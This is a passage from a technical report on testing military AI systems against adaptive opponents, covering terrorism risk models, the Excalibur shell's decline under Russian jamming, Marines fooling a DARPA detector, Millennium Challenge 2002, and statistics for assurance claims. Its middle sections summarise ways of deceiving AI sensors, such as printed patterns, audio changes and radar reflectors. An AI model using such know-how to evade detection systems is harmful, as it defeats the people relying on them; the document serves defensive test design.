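where $P(A)$ is the chance of an attack, $P(S \mid A)$ is the chance that it succeeds if it happens, and $C$ is the harm a success would do. They accepted that $P(A)$ is usually the hardest to estimate. But they regard a probability as a degree of belief given what the analyst knows now. The analyst assumes today's defences and the terrorists' current aims and abilities, then reassesses the probabilities when the defences change. On this view, there is "no fundamental difference" between estimating the chance of an attack and estimating the chance of a flood.

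They also pointed out that governments already act on such judgements, usually expressed in words, which can mislead. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, took this to mean odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, a disagreement that using a number would at least have exposed.

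Even if a model of the attacker replaces the experts' probabilities, someone still has to judge what the attacker wants and what it has noticed. Ezell and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists know about a particular new defence or have changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the reassessed risk beside the original.

Standard game theory requires even more. Rios and Rios Insua (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, criticise it for assuming "common knowledge", meaning that each side knows the other's aims, beliefs and options as well as its own. Governments and terrorists work hard to hide this information.

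### Estimates that defeat or fulfil themselves

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox had both worked on the council's report. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they used small invented examples to argue that attackers do differ from floods.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the ranking. The attacker chooses the third, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two may be too hard. This choice makes the ranking wrong, since the attacks rated most likely now have no chance of happening.

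A less confident attacker might instead read the defender's analysis to find out which attack is most likely to succeed, and choose that one. The estimate would then come true because the attacker followed it, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

Both examples require the attacker to learn the defender's estimates, so secrecy would help. But a defender may reveal its ranking by spending money according to it. The National Research Council assumed that large defensive investments are impossible to hide.

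### Two plans and one budget

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the defender keeps its analysis secret. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and both sides know this. The attacker cares only about success. Without a defence, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split its budget, which would cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

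A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and concludes that the defender should guard B. This is correct if the attacker has only these odds to go on, because guarding B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance of good news, in which case it carries out B. Otherwise it switches to A, which succeeds three times in ten. The expected savings become

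$$\text{guard B: } 0.6 \times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000,$$

$$\text{split: } 0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

Splitting is now better, although the defender has the same information about the two plans as before. The best defense depends on whether the attacker could learn something that would change its choice. If research could only move B's chance of success to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, the attacker would choose B whatever it found, and the defender would again be right to guard B.

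### Hedging against what the attacker knows

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out cannot assign a single probability to each plan, but can list the possibilities. Brown and Cox call such a list an uncertainty set. The table shows their three cases, with expected deaths calculated from their figures.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance it tries A | Chance it tries B | Expected deaths if the defender guards B | Expected deaths if the defender splits |
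|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would change its choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(Brown and Cox's summary gives 1 as a possible probability for A where their own working gives 0. In the last row, the attacker picks A if both plans would work.)

Robust choice means picking the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the set. The worst-case expected loss is 342,000 lives for guarding B and 144,000 for splitting, so the robust choice is to split.

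Splitting adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't learn anything useful. A defender choosing between only the first two rows would do better on average by guarding B, unless it thought there was at least a 62.5% chance that the attacker could test plan B. Robust choice doesn't require the defender to estimate that chance, which helps when there is no evidence about it but wastes any evidence that exists.

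Brown and Cox also argue that a better-informed attacker can pose less of a threat. If it can check both plans, it will find 28% of the time that neither would work, and won't attack. The chance of an attempt therefore falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. Brown and Cox describe this as the defender's lowest-risk case, which is true of attempts but not of successful attacks.

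Neither more information nor a longer list of tactics can hurt an attacker that wants only to succeed. But more information can reduce deaths if the attacker's aims differ from what the defender fears. If the defender had guarded only against A, full information would cut expected deaths from 600,000 to 450,000, because the attacker would sometimes choose the plan that killed fewer people. No sensible defender would guard only against A here, though. Brown and Cox's practical advice is more convincing. They recommend making attacks look unattractive as well as making them harder. Engineers can't make a sensor fault less likely by making it look unattractive.

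### When past success rates point the wrong way

Another of their examples concerns records of past attacks. There are two types of attack, called X and Y here, and two groups of attackers. The defender sees only the bottom row of this table.

| Attackers | Successes with X | Successes with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
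| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with Y than with X. X looks about four times as dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers nearly always used it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens its protection against X and the attackers switch to Y, each group's success rate will roughly double. A defender could have thousands of accurate records and still spend its money in the wrong place, because the records don't show who chose which attack.

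### The 2011 exchange

Ezell and Collins answered with a letter to the journal. Brown and Cox quoted several of the letter's objections and replied to them in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011).

The letter called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. This is true, but their own example shows that analysts don't always need it. The defender in the two-plan case doesn't know what the attacker's research found, but can still work out that there is a 0.4 chance the attacker will use plan A. The defender needs to know only what the attacker is able to find out, though without that the example doesn't give a single answer.

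Ezell and Collins also objected that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox correctly answered that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The examples show that the risk formula can recommend the wrong defence, but not how often this happens with real budgets or how much better the alternatives would do.

The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Brown and Cox cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which they said found expert forecasts of political events slightly less useful than random guesses. The letter cited a US military research programme for predicting crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox replied by citing an evaluation of that programme, which found that very simple models came close to the target by assuming that whatever had been happening would continue. Such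 models miss the start and end of every conflict. This evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts of new tactics based on old ones, but it also casts doubt on expert guesses about what attackers want, which the rival models need.

The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues agreed that analysts must reassess probabilities when defences change, and Brown and Cox urged analysts to try to model an attacker's future information.

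### Working out the attacker's decision

Several researchers tried to combine the two approaches by modelling the attacker's decision in detail. One of the council's proposed alternatives, developed by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, has three stages. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. If $D_{d,a}$ is the expected damage from attack $a$ against defence $d$, and $M_{d,a,m}$ is how much the defender's response $m$ reduces it, the defender solves

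$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a}\ \min_{m}\ \left(D_{d,a} - M_{d,a,m}\right).$$

For example, the defender might buy one of two anthrax vaccines. After an attack, it can hand out only a vaccine it has already bought. Parnell and colleagues have also modelled bioterrorism as a sequence of defence, attack and response.

In the two-plan example, an attacker who sees the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible will use plan A if the defender guards only against plan B, causing 300,000 expected deaths. If the defender splits its budget, the attacker can cause at most 120,000. So splitting is also the better choice under this model, even when the attacker can't do research. The model needs no expert estimate of how likely each attack is, but it assumes that the attacker sees the investments and wants exactly what the defender fears. The council called the model very conservative and considered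 that caution good management. If the attacker wants something else, the defender will do better than predicted.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to one problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly how likely each of the attacker's choices is, particularly when the attacker adapts to the defence. Modelling the attacker's decision helped by breaking this judgement into smaller parts and showing explicitly how the risk shifts when the defences change.

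Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks introduced in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009), keeps the probabilities but derives them from a model of the attacker. The defender writes down the attacker's decision problem and describes its own uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. A computer then draws one possible set of aims and beliefs, works out the attacker's best option, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability of attack $a$ is the share of draws in which it comes out best:

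$$p_D(a) = \Pr\left[a = \arg\max_{x} \Psi_A(x)\right].$$

Here $\Psi_A(x)$ is the expected value of option $x$ to the attacker, which varies from draw to draw because the defender is unsure what the attacker wants and believes.

Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with invented figures for a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The government thinks a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. It considers two types of hijacker, the first with probability 0.8 and the second 0.2. Over 10,000 draws, the first type attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%, so the overall probability of an attempt is 0.75. On a scale of 0 to 100, the expected outcome is worth 74.0 to the government with marshals and 45.9 without them.

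The government doesn't need to trust the 0.75 very much. With these figures, marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31%. For both types of hijacker the chance is higher than that, so the government would choose marshals whatever the mix. Calculating the probability at which a decision would change is often more useful than arguing over the probability itself.

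One difficulty is that the attacker's choice depends on what it expects the defender to do, which depends on what it thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. In this method, the defender follows the chain until it runs out of information, uses a deliberately vague probability distribution for the next step, and checks whether the answer depends heavily on that distribution. The defender can also make different assumptions about how the attacker reasons, according to *Adversarial risk analysis*, an overview by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2022).

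A second example from Rios and Rios Insua shows what happens if the defender misjudges the attacker. The defender has half of its resources at each of two sites, and the chance of stopping an attack on a site equals that site's share. The attacker can't see the original split but can see any later move, and the defender thinks the attacker overestimates the first site's share. The method recommends moving 15% of the total to the second site. It gives a 94% chance that the attacker will then choose the second site, which raises the chance of stopping the attack from 50% to about 63%. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker and it attacks the first site, the chance of stopping it is only 35%.

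Researchers have also applied the method to a ship owner's defences against Somali pirates (*Adversarial Risk Analysis*, 2013). Rios and Rios Insua acknowledge that real problems may involve hundreds of possible decisions and that the calculations could become intractable without simplification.

### What test planners can use

A test of the base-defence system estimates $P(S \mid A)$, the chance that a raid gets through if the enemy uses a particular tactic. The dispute is mostly about $P(A)$, the chance that the enemy will use that tactic. Testers can fly the low approach in haze and report how often it works without settling that dispute, but to combine the results for different tactics into one average, they have to weight each tactic by how likely the enemy is to use it.

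Probabilities for enemy tactics are still useful in planning a test, because testers can't fly every possible case. If intelligence analysts think low approaches are likely, testers can reasonably schedule more of them. If the analysts are wrong, the results for other tactics will be less precise but still unbiased. Using the same probabilities to average the results is riskier, because any error in them distorts the final figure.

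The two terms are less separate than they appear in the formula. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker strikes only when the chance of success that day is above some threshold, like the airfield attacker who waits for haze, so how often it succeeds depends on its patience as well as its tactic. Skill matters too, as the table of attacks X and Y shows. If a red team's best pilots fly all the decoy raids and its novices fly all the low approaches, decoys will look more dangerous than they are. Testers can reduce this problem by recording who flew each raid and giving both tactics to pilots of similar skill.

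Planners can also use uncertainty sets to decide how much access to the system a test opponent should have. If they don't know whether an enemy has only watched the system or has captured a unit, they can test both cases without guessing how likely each one is.

The methods for dividing a national budget also have to account for where attackers will go next, which a test of one system can't show. If an enemy avoids the airfield because of its interceptors and attacks an unguarded fuel depot nearby, the system's measured failure rate will stay the same.

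## Do real enemies adapt as these tests assume?

A test against an adaptive opponent assumes that a real enemy will notice what a system does badly and exploit it before the developers can respond. Evidence from war and military exercises mostly supports this. But the enemies in these cases used much cruder methods than laboratory opponents do, and they took between a day and several months to adapt.

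### A guided shell in Ukraine

The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell guided by satellite signals. A confidential Ukrainian study covered nearly 3,000 of these shells, fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times's account of the study, the share of shells that hit their targets fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August, so the number needed for each hit rose from about two to about 17.

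The Japan Times (2024), carrying a New York Times article, reported that Excalibur shells worked well at first and got worse as Russian forces adapted their defences. Ukrainian commanders and researchers blamed Russian jamming. Russian troops didn't need access to the shell's software to adapt, because its reliance on satellite guidance was public knowledge and they could see where the shells landed.

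The Washington Post reported the story first. Its article, which the Sun Journal carried, put the final hit rate below 10% and said Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. But both newspapers relied on the same confidential Ukrainian reports, so their figures don't confirm each other. According to the study, its data for the later months were incomplete. The monthly rates also combine different fronts, crews and targets, and changes in that mix could explain part of the fall. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis of Russian missile strikes by a British defence institute, similarly warns that an interception rate suggests a steady chance of success, when a few unusual events may account for most of the change.

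It is also unclear how quickly the Russians adapted. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Patt said that Excalibur's hit rate fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The Ukrainian study suggests about seven months, and it is the better guide because it counted shells. Patt also said that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before Russian electronic warfare forces its users to reprogram or replace it, and that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks. His figures are round, and he was using them to argue for software that armed forces can change quickly, but even the slower estimates are shorter than many software update cycles.

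Other satellite-guided weapons had similar trouble. The Ukrainian reports also covered the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb. Oliynyk (2024), in *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine*, relayed the Post's claim that jamming had affected HIMARS rocket systems. According to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, leaked US documents suggest that jamming also affected air-dropped JDAM bombs.

This pattern slightly weakens the case as evidence for adaptive testing. The Russians seem to have got better at jamming satellite guidance in general, so they may never have studied Excalibur in particular. A test plan with "GPS jamming" as a factor would have included the right tactic, though perhaps not at the right strength, so the case doesn't show an enemy inventing a tactic that no planner could have listed. But it is good evidence that enemies do more of what works, which is enough to make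 an average over tactics misleading.

### Eight Marines and a robot

A better-known story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded.

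To evade an AI security camera, two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind the branches of a fir tree. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre the story, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. The retellings differ on who devised the game, which matters to testers. Business Insider says the Marines did, while Root's words in Task & Purpose suggest that it was his idea.

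The Marines had no technical knowledge of the detector, but they had supplied the examples it learned from, so they knew more about it than most enemies would. They used that knowledge to devise a set of tricks in at most a day.

It is less clear that they adapted as these tests assume, because nobody in the story tries something, fails and changes plan. Several different tricks worked, so the detector may have been bad at recognising anyone who wasn't walking. In that case, a scripted test with a few odd movements would have exposed the problem without an opponent. The robots in Gleave and colleagues' study, by contrast, mostly coped with odd behaviour.

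Task & Purpose also gives no figure for how often the system detected Marines who simply walked up to it that day, so nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the tricks. Scharre told the magazine that the result didn't indicate what AI could do by 2023. The story does show that people with no technical training can think of simple tactics that the developers left out of the training data.

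### The opposing force that won too early

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million US military exercise with more than 13,500 participants. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran it with both live troops and simulated forces to assess a war-fighting concept called "rapid decisive operations". It did not test an autonomous system, but it is useful here because the organisers took away the opponent's freedom of action partway through, and both sides left a record of it.

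Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing force, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He described his side of the exercise in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified 11 years after a journalist requested it (National Security Archive, 2024). *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives a fuller account, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved.

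Van Riper had no access to the US side's data and instead followed simulated news broadcasts and reports from his own units. He knew that US forces were good at intercepting radio messages, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. On 26 July, about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use in an attack flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no US reaction. He had also received an ultimatum that he expected his government to reject.

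Van Riper decided to strike first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. In the simulation, the attack sank 19 US ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper thought the attack took five or ten minutes.

A flaw in the simulation had stopped US missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when a retired naval officer reassessed the battle without any hits from air-launched missiles, US losses fell by only one ship. The exercise's controllers nevertheless ruled that the attack had destroyed just four ships, and they returned the other sunk ships to the exercise.

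They did this because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had only a 36-hour window. According to Zenko, the US side also learned from its defeat and fended off later attacks. Up to that point, the organisers had roughly followed good test practice, which is to find a weakness, repair it and try again.

The restrictions that followed were much more damaging. The controllers forbade the opposing force to fire on incoming transport aircraft and told it to put its air defences in the open, where US forces could destroy them. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. A new rule for night operations on land let only US forces start a fight. Later, when the US side couldn't gather enough strength to take four islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two of them.

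Zenko warns that most accounts of the exercise rely on the view of Van Riper, who was a prominent sceptic of the concepts in it. Zenko told Jones, in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, that Joint Forces Command had a huge exercise to run and could refloat ships if the exercise required it. But the command conceded in its own final report that limits on the opposing force had grown until "the end state was scripted".

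The command's deputy commander still claimed that the exercise had validated its concepts. An article in War on the Rocks argues that nobody should ever claim this of a single wargame, although a wargame can expose problems. The same caution applies to the sinking of the fleet. It was one simulated battle, and few foreign commanders could know US forces as well as Van Riper, who had spent a career learning how they fight. The exercise does show that an opponent allowed to choose the timing can quickly find a serious weakness, and that organisers with a schedule to keep may respond by restricting the opponent.

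### Cheap tricks and tailored attacks

None of these opponents used a neural network's internal workings to compute a pattern that makes it err, as much academic work on attacking AI does. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examined whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide something valuable from US sensors. They concluded that most such attacks would be infeasible in practice.

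Lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle for attackers. In one experiment, a simple image classifier labelled 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier cut this to 8%. One who had neither the training data nor the classifier's design, and had to build a substitute, still cut it to 18%. But these attackers could alter every pixel directly. In war, that would mean breaking into the computer network that carries the images, and an enemy who had done that could probably cause worse damage in other ways.

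The researchers then tested a physical attack by attaching printed patterns to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three detection models. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the real footage, the patterns stopped interfering with detection once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the details were too small for the camera to capture. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from a more distant aircraft might take a pattern the size of a football field.

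They also argued that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would fail to hide a moving vehicle, because video at 30 frames a second would still give one correct identification about every 3.3 seconds. This argument is less convincing than the altitude result because it assumes, as they acknowledge, that errors in different frames are independent. That is doubtful, since neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, and a pattern that fools one will probably fool the next.

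Cruder methods did better in their audio experiment, which used software that identifies speakers from recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by just 10% significantly lowered accuracy, and listeners couldn't hear the difference. Comparing this with the computed attack is a little unfair, because its inventors designed that attack to fool transcription software. But the computed attack also required detailed knowledge of its target, and it failed when the researchers played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

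Results for radar were more mixed. In a simulation, placing a cheap, foot-wide metal reflector on each vehicle cut a detector's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56. This is encouraging, but it covers only one known countermeasure. Zhang and colleagues expected that larger reflectors could still hide a scene completely, though doing so would draw attention to the area.

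These findings are a good reason not to spend most of a test budget on printed patterns. They are weak evidence against enemies adapting in general, because jamming, cardboard boxes and static require no knowledge of a model. The study also left out decoys, which may be a more natural choice for attacking an airfield that has a limited stock of interceptors.

### Access, time and coordination

Other researchers think enemies would attack the computers around a model before trying to fool the model itself. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes cyber attacks on AI systems as often more practical than mathematical ones, assuming the attacker can get into the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks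 on AI models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes protecting models through the design of the wider system and its procedures. This advice is sensible for attacks that arrive through a network, but it wouldn't have stopped the Marines, who didn't use one.

The defender can adapt too. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and sending out a software update then takes hours. An attack the defender notices might therefore work only once. But noticing can take much longer, since an attack that hides something is designed not to raise an alarm. Some weaknesses also have no quick software fix. The Ukrainian assessments concluded that Excalibur, in its existing versions, had "lost its potential", and the army stopped firing it.

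An enemy also has to spread what it learns. If one drone pilot discovers that the base-defence system ignores slow aircraft, the discovery helps little until other pilots hear about it and their commanders change the plan. An exercise in which eight Marines stand next to each other skips this step, and so does a trained attacker that stores everything in one network. Excalibur may have taken months to decline partly because of such delays, though jammers also take time to build and move.

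All these cases show that enemies can adapt, but not how often they do, because of what journalists choose to report. They write about weapons that stop working and tests that fail embarrassingly. They seldom write about weaknesses that an enemy could easily have found but didn't.

### What to give the test opponent

At a minimum, a test should let the opponent read public descriptions of the system, watch it operate and learn the results of earlier attempts against it. The successful opponents in these cases had roughly this much information, and none needed the system's code. A red team that gets less will probably be weaker than a competent enemy.

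If testers also give the opponent a copy of the software, as an enemy might get from a captured unit, they should report those results separately. However much the opponent knows, its attack should have to work through real sensors at a realistic distance, because the printed patterns failed under those conditions. If the opponent starts inside the computer network, the test also measures cyber security, and testers should state this in the report.

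Speed is harder to set, because calendar time is a poor measure of how much an enemy can learn. Russian forces had thousands of Excalibur shells to learn from, while an enemy who raids an airfield twice a year would have very little. Testers could instead count the engagements an enemy is likely to see between software updates. If the enemy is likely to raid the airfield thirty times between updates, the red team should be able to study about thirty raids before the scored runs. It could do this in a week or two, even if the real enemy would need six months. However, an enemy may need only a day to prepare simple physical tricks, and software updates are unlikely to come that quickly.

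Testers should also leave the opponent free to choose its own moves after it wins. They may need to restart a run, and safety rules will always forbid some tactics in a live trial. But they should record each restriction and the reason for it, and treat any run in which they dictate the opponent's moves as a scripted attack.

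## What can each kind of test support in an assurance claim?

Suppose the base-defence system faces forty raids and lets no drone through. If the testers drew those raids at random from a stated mix of conditions, they can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most about 7% of raids from that mix. If a red team flew all forty in one campaign, learning as it went, the testers can claim only that this team failed with the drones, information and time it had.

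### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are what must be true for the system to be acceptable. Evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in service.

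A review of 240 documented testing practices assessed how well they would work for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. It concluded that the weak part is the argument that test results will hold in the field. A programme can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour there.

For the airfield, the evidence might be 300 simulated raids without a failure, and the claim might be that the real system rarely fails. The argument from one to the other assumes, among other things, that the simulated radar behaves like the real one and that the simulated weather matches conditions at the site. The 300 raids don't test either assumption.

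A defeater is a reason that would make the argument fail. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building assurance cases, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording of a drone reaching the fuel store. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true. An example would be discovering that the real radar loses small objects against the treeline but the simulated one never does. An opponent can supply a rebutting defeater by beating the system, and an undercutting one by showing that an attacker can choose something the testers had left to chance.

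*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how engineers can answer a defeater with new evidence, add claims to the argument, or judge that the defeater doesn't apply. Flaws in reasoning are harder to spot. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes circular arguments, which assume their own conclusion. For example, if a red team had orders to fly only the tactics on a list, a tester would be arguing in a circle by claiming that the list is complete because the red team found no others.

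Small doubts about the parts of a case also add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to part of a case about whether an AI model could help people carry out cyber attacks. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so being 95% confident in the whole required being 99.3% confident in each ($0.993^7 \approx 0.95$). The calculation treats the components as independent, and separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach. But few people could honestly say they were 99.3% confident that a test plan covers every tactic an enemy has. Barrett and colleagues also recommend bringing in outsiders to look for flaws in the case, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

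### Random runs without a failure

A run of successes doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate can plausibly be. If the system fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that would make a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05, \qquad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

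The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1%. With 40, the exact limit is 7.2%, and the approximation gives 7.5%.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Testers can choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so 300 clean runs give a limit of about 1.5%.

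The strongest claim that 300 random runs without a failure can support is that, with 95% confidence, the tested software version fails in less than 1% of raids drawn independently from the stated mix of conditions. If the runs took place in a simulator, the claim covers only raids in that simulator.

Test runs can easily fail to be independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests for harmful output from AI models and warns that similar test cases provide less information than their number suggests. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs in each group of similar ones and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the testers fly their 300 raids on thirty afternoons, ten per afternoon, with the same weather and crew all afternoon. If the correlation is 0.1, the 300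 raids are equivalent to about 158 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

The testers also have to notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If nobody at the airfield sees a drone slip past, the testers will count that raid as a success.

Random testing is of little use for very rare failures. Showing that the system fails less than once in 100,000 raids would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. Clean results also do little to separate good versions from bad ones. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid controller saved at different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results could not rank those 36. The method that predicted dangerous starts exposed the weaker versions and selected one that was more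 than three times as reliable.

### When an opponent chooses the raids

Suppose one in every thousand raids in the testers' mix uses slow drones, and the system misses 90% of those raids but stops all the others. Its failure rate is then 0.09%, so the claim of less than 1% is true, and 300 random runs have a 76% chance of showing no failures. But the claim is true only for that mix, and an attacker who sends only slow drones will get through 90% of the time.

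More generally, Kaur argues that finding no failures on one distribution of cases does not limit the failure rate on another, unless some further assumption links the two.

One possible link is a limit on how much more common the attacker can make any type of raid. Let $q(x)$ be how often raid $x$ occurs in the test, $r(x)$ how often the attacker uses it, and $f(x)$ the chance that the system fails against it. If $r(x)$ is never more than $k$ times $q(x)$, then

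$$\sum_x r(x)\,f(x) \le k \sum_x q(x)\,f(x).$$

If haze comes on half of all days, an attacker who waits for it but otherwise follows the testers' mix of raids can at most double the frequency of any raid. So $k$ is 2, and the limit rises from 1% to 2%. For the attacker with slow drones, $k$ is 1,000, and the formula gives a useless limit of 1,000%. Testers can sometimes justify a small $k$ for the weather but seldom for tactics, because an enemy who finds a rare tactic that works may use nothing else.

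### What a search result proves

A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists in the simulator. The strongest claim this supports is that "in this simulator, this software version lets a drone reach the fuel store under this recorded sequence of conditions." Anyone can check the claim by replaying the sequence. We don't know whether the real system would also fail until someone reproduces the conditions with real sensors.

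One such failure refutes a claim that the system never fails, but not a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time, because the search was designed to find failures. In a random sample, a single failure can even support the second claim. With Kaur's figures, one failure in 520 random trials is about seven times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce about five failures on average. As *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues, one credible failure with serious consequences can justify a repair even when nobody knows how common it is.

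A search that finds nothing supports a much narrower claim, such as "This algorithm found no failure in this version in 20,000 runs over these ranges of wind, visibility and camera faults." The testers can't apply the rule of three to the 20,000 runs, because the algorithm used earlier results to choose later cases. It may have concentrated most of its runs in a small part of those ranges where failures are unlikely.

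Uesato and colleagues reported a case in which a search missed real failures. They restarted each of five humanoid controllers from the conditions that had made it fall during training. One controller didn't fall from any of them, although random testing showed that it still fell from other starting conditions. It had apparently learned to handle the old conditions without losing every weakness.

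An exhaustive search can support a stronger claim. If the simulator always gives the same result for the same settings, testers can run all 243 combinations of the five airfield factors and, if every run passes, state that none of those combinations fails in that simulator. They still can't make that claim about visibilities between the levels they tested.

If the results vary by chance, each combination needs many runs. To be 95% confident that every one of the 243 failure rates is below 1%, testers can divide the 5% risk of error equally among the combinations. Each then needs

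$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/243)}{\ln 0.99} \approx 845$$

clean runs, or about 205,000 in total. This is far more than 300, but it also covers an opponent who may pick any of those combinations before the raid. Whichever one the opponent picks, the failure rate is below 1%.

### What an opponent's result proves

When an opponent wins, its success rate is a lower limit on what a best response could achieve. Subtracting the failure rate against the reference level of play gives a lower limit on exploitability. Suppose a trained attacker gets through in 45 of 100 fresh raids. Allowing for chance, the testers can claim: "An opponent with these permitted actions gets a drone through this version in at least 36% of raids, with 95% confidence." If the reference is the random mix, where the failure rate is below 1%, exploitability is at least 0.35. (Confidence in that figure is only 90%, because either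 of the two estimates could be wrong.)

The claim matters only if a real enemy could take those actions too.

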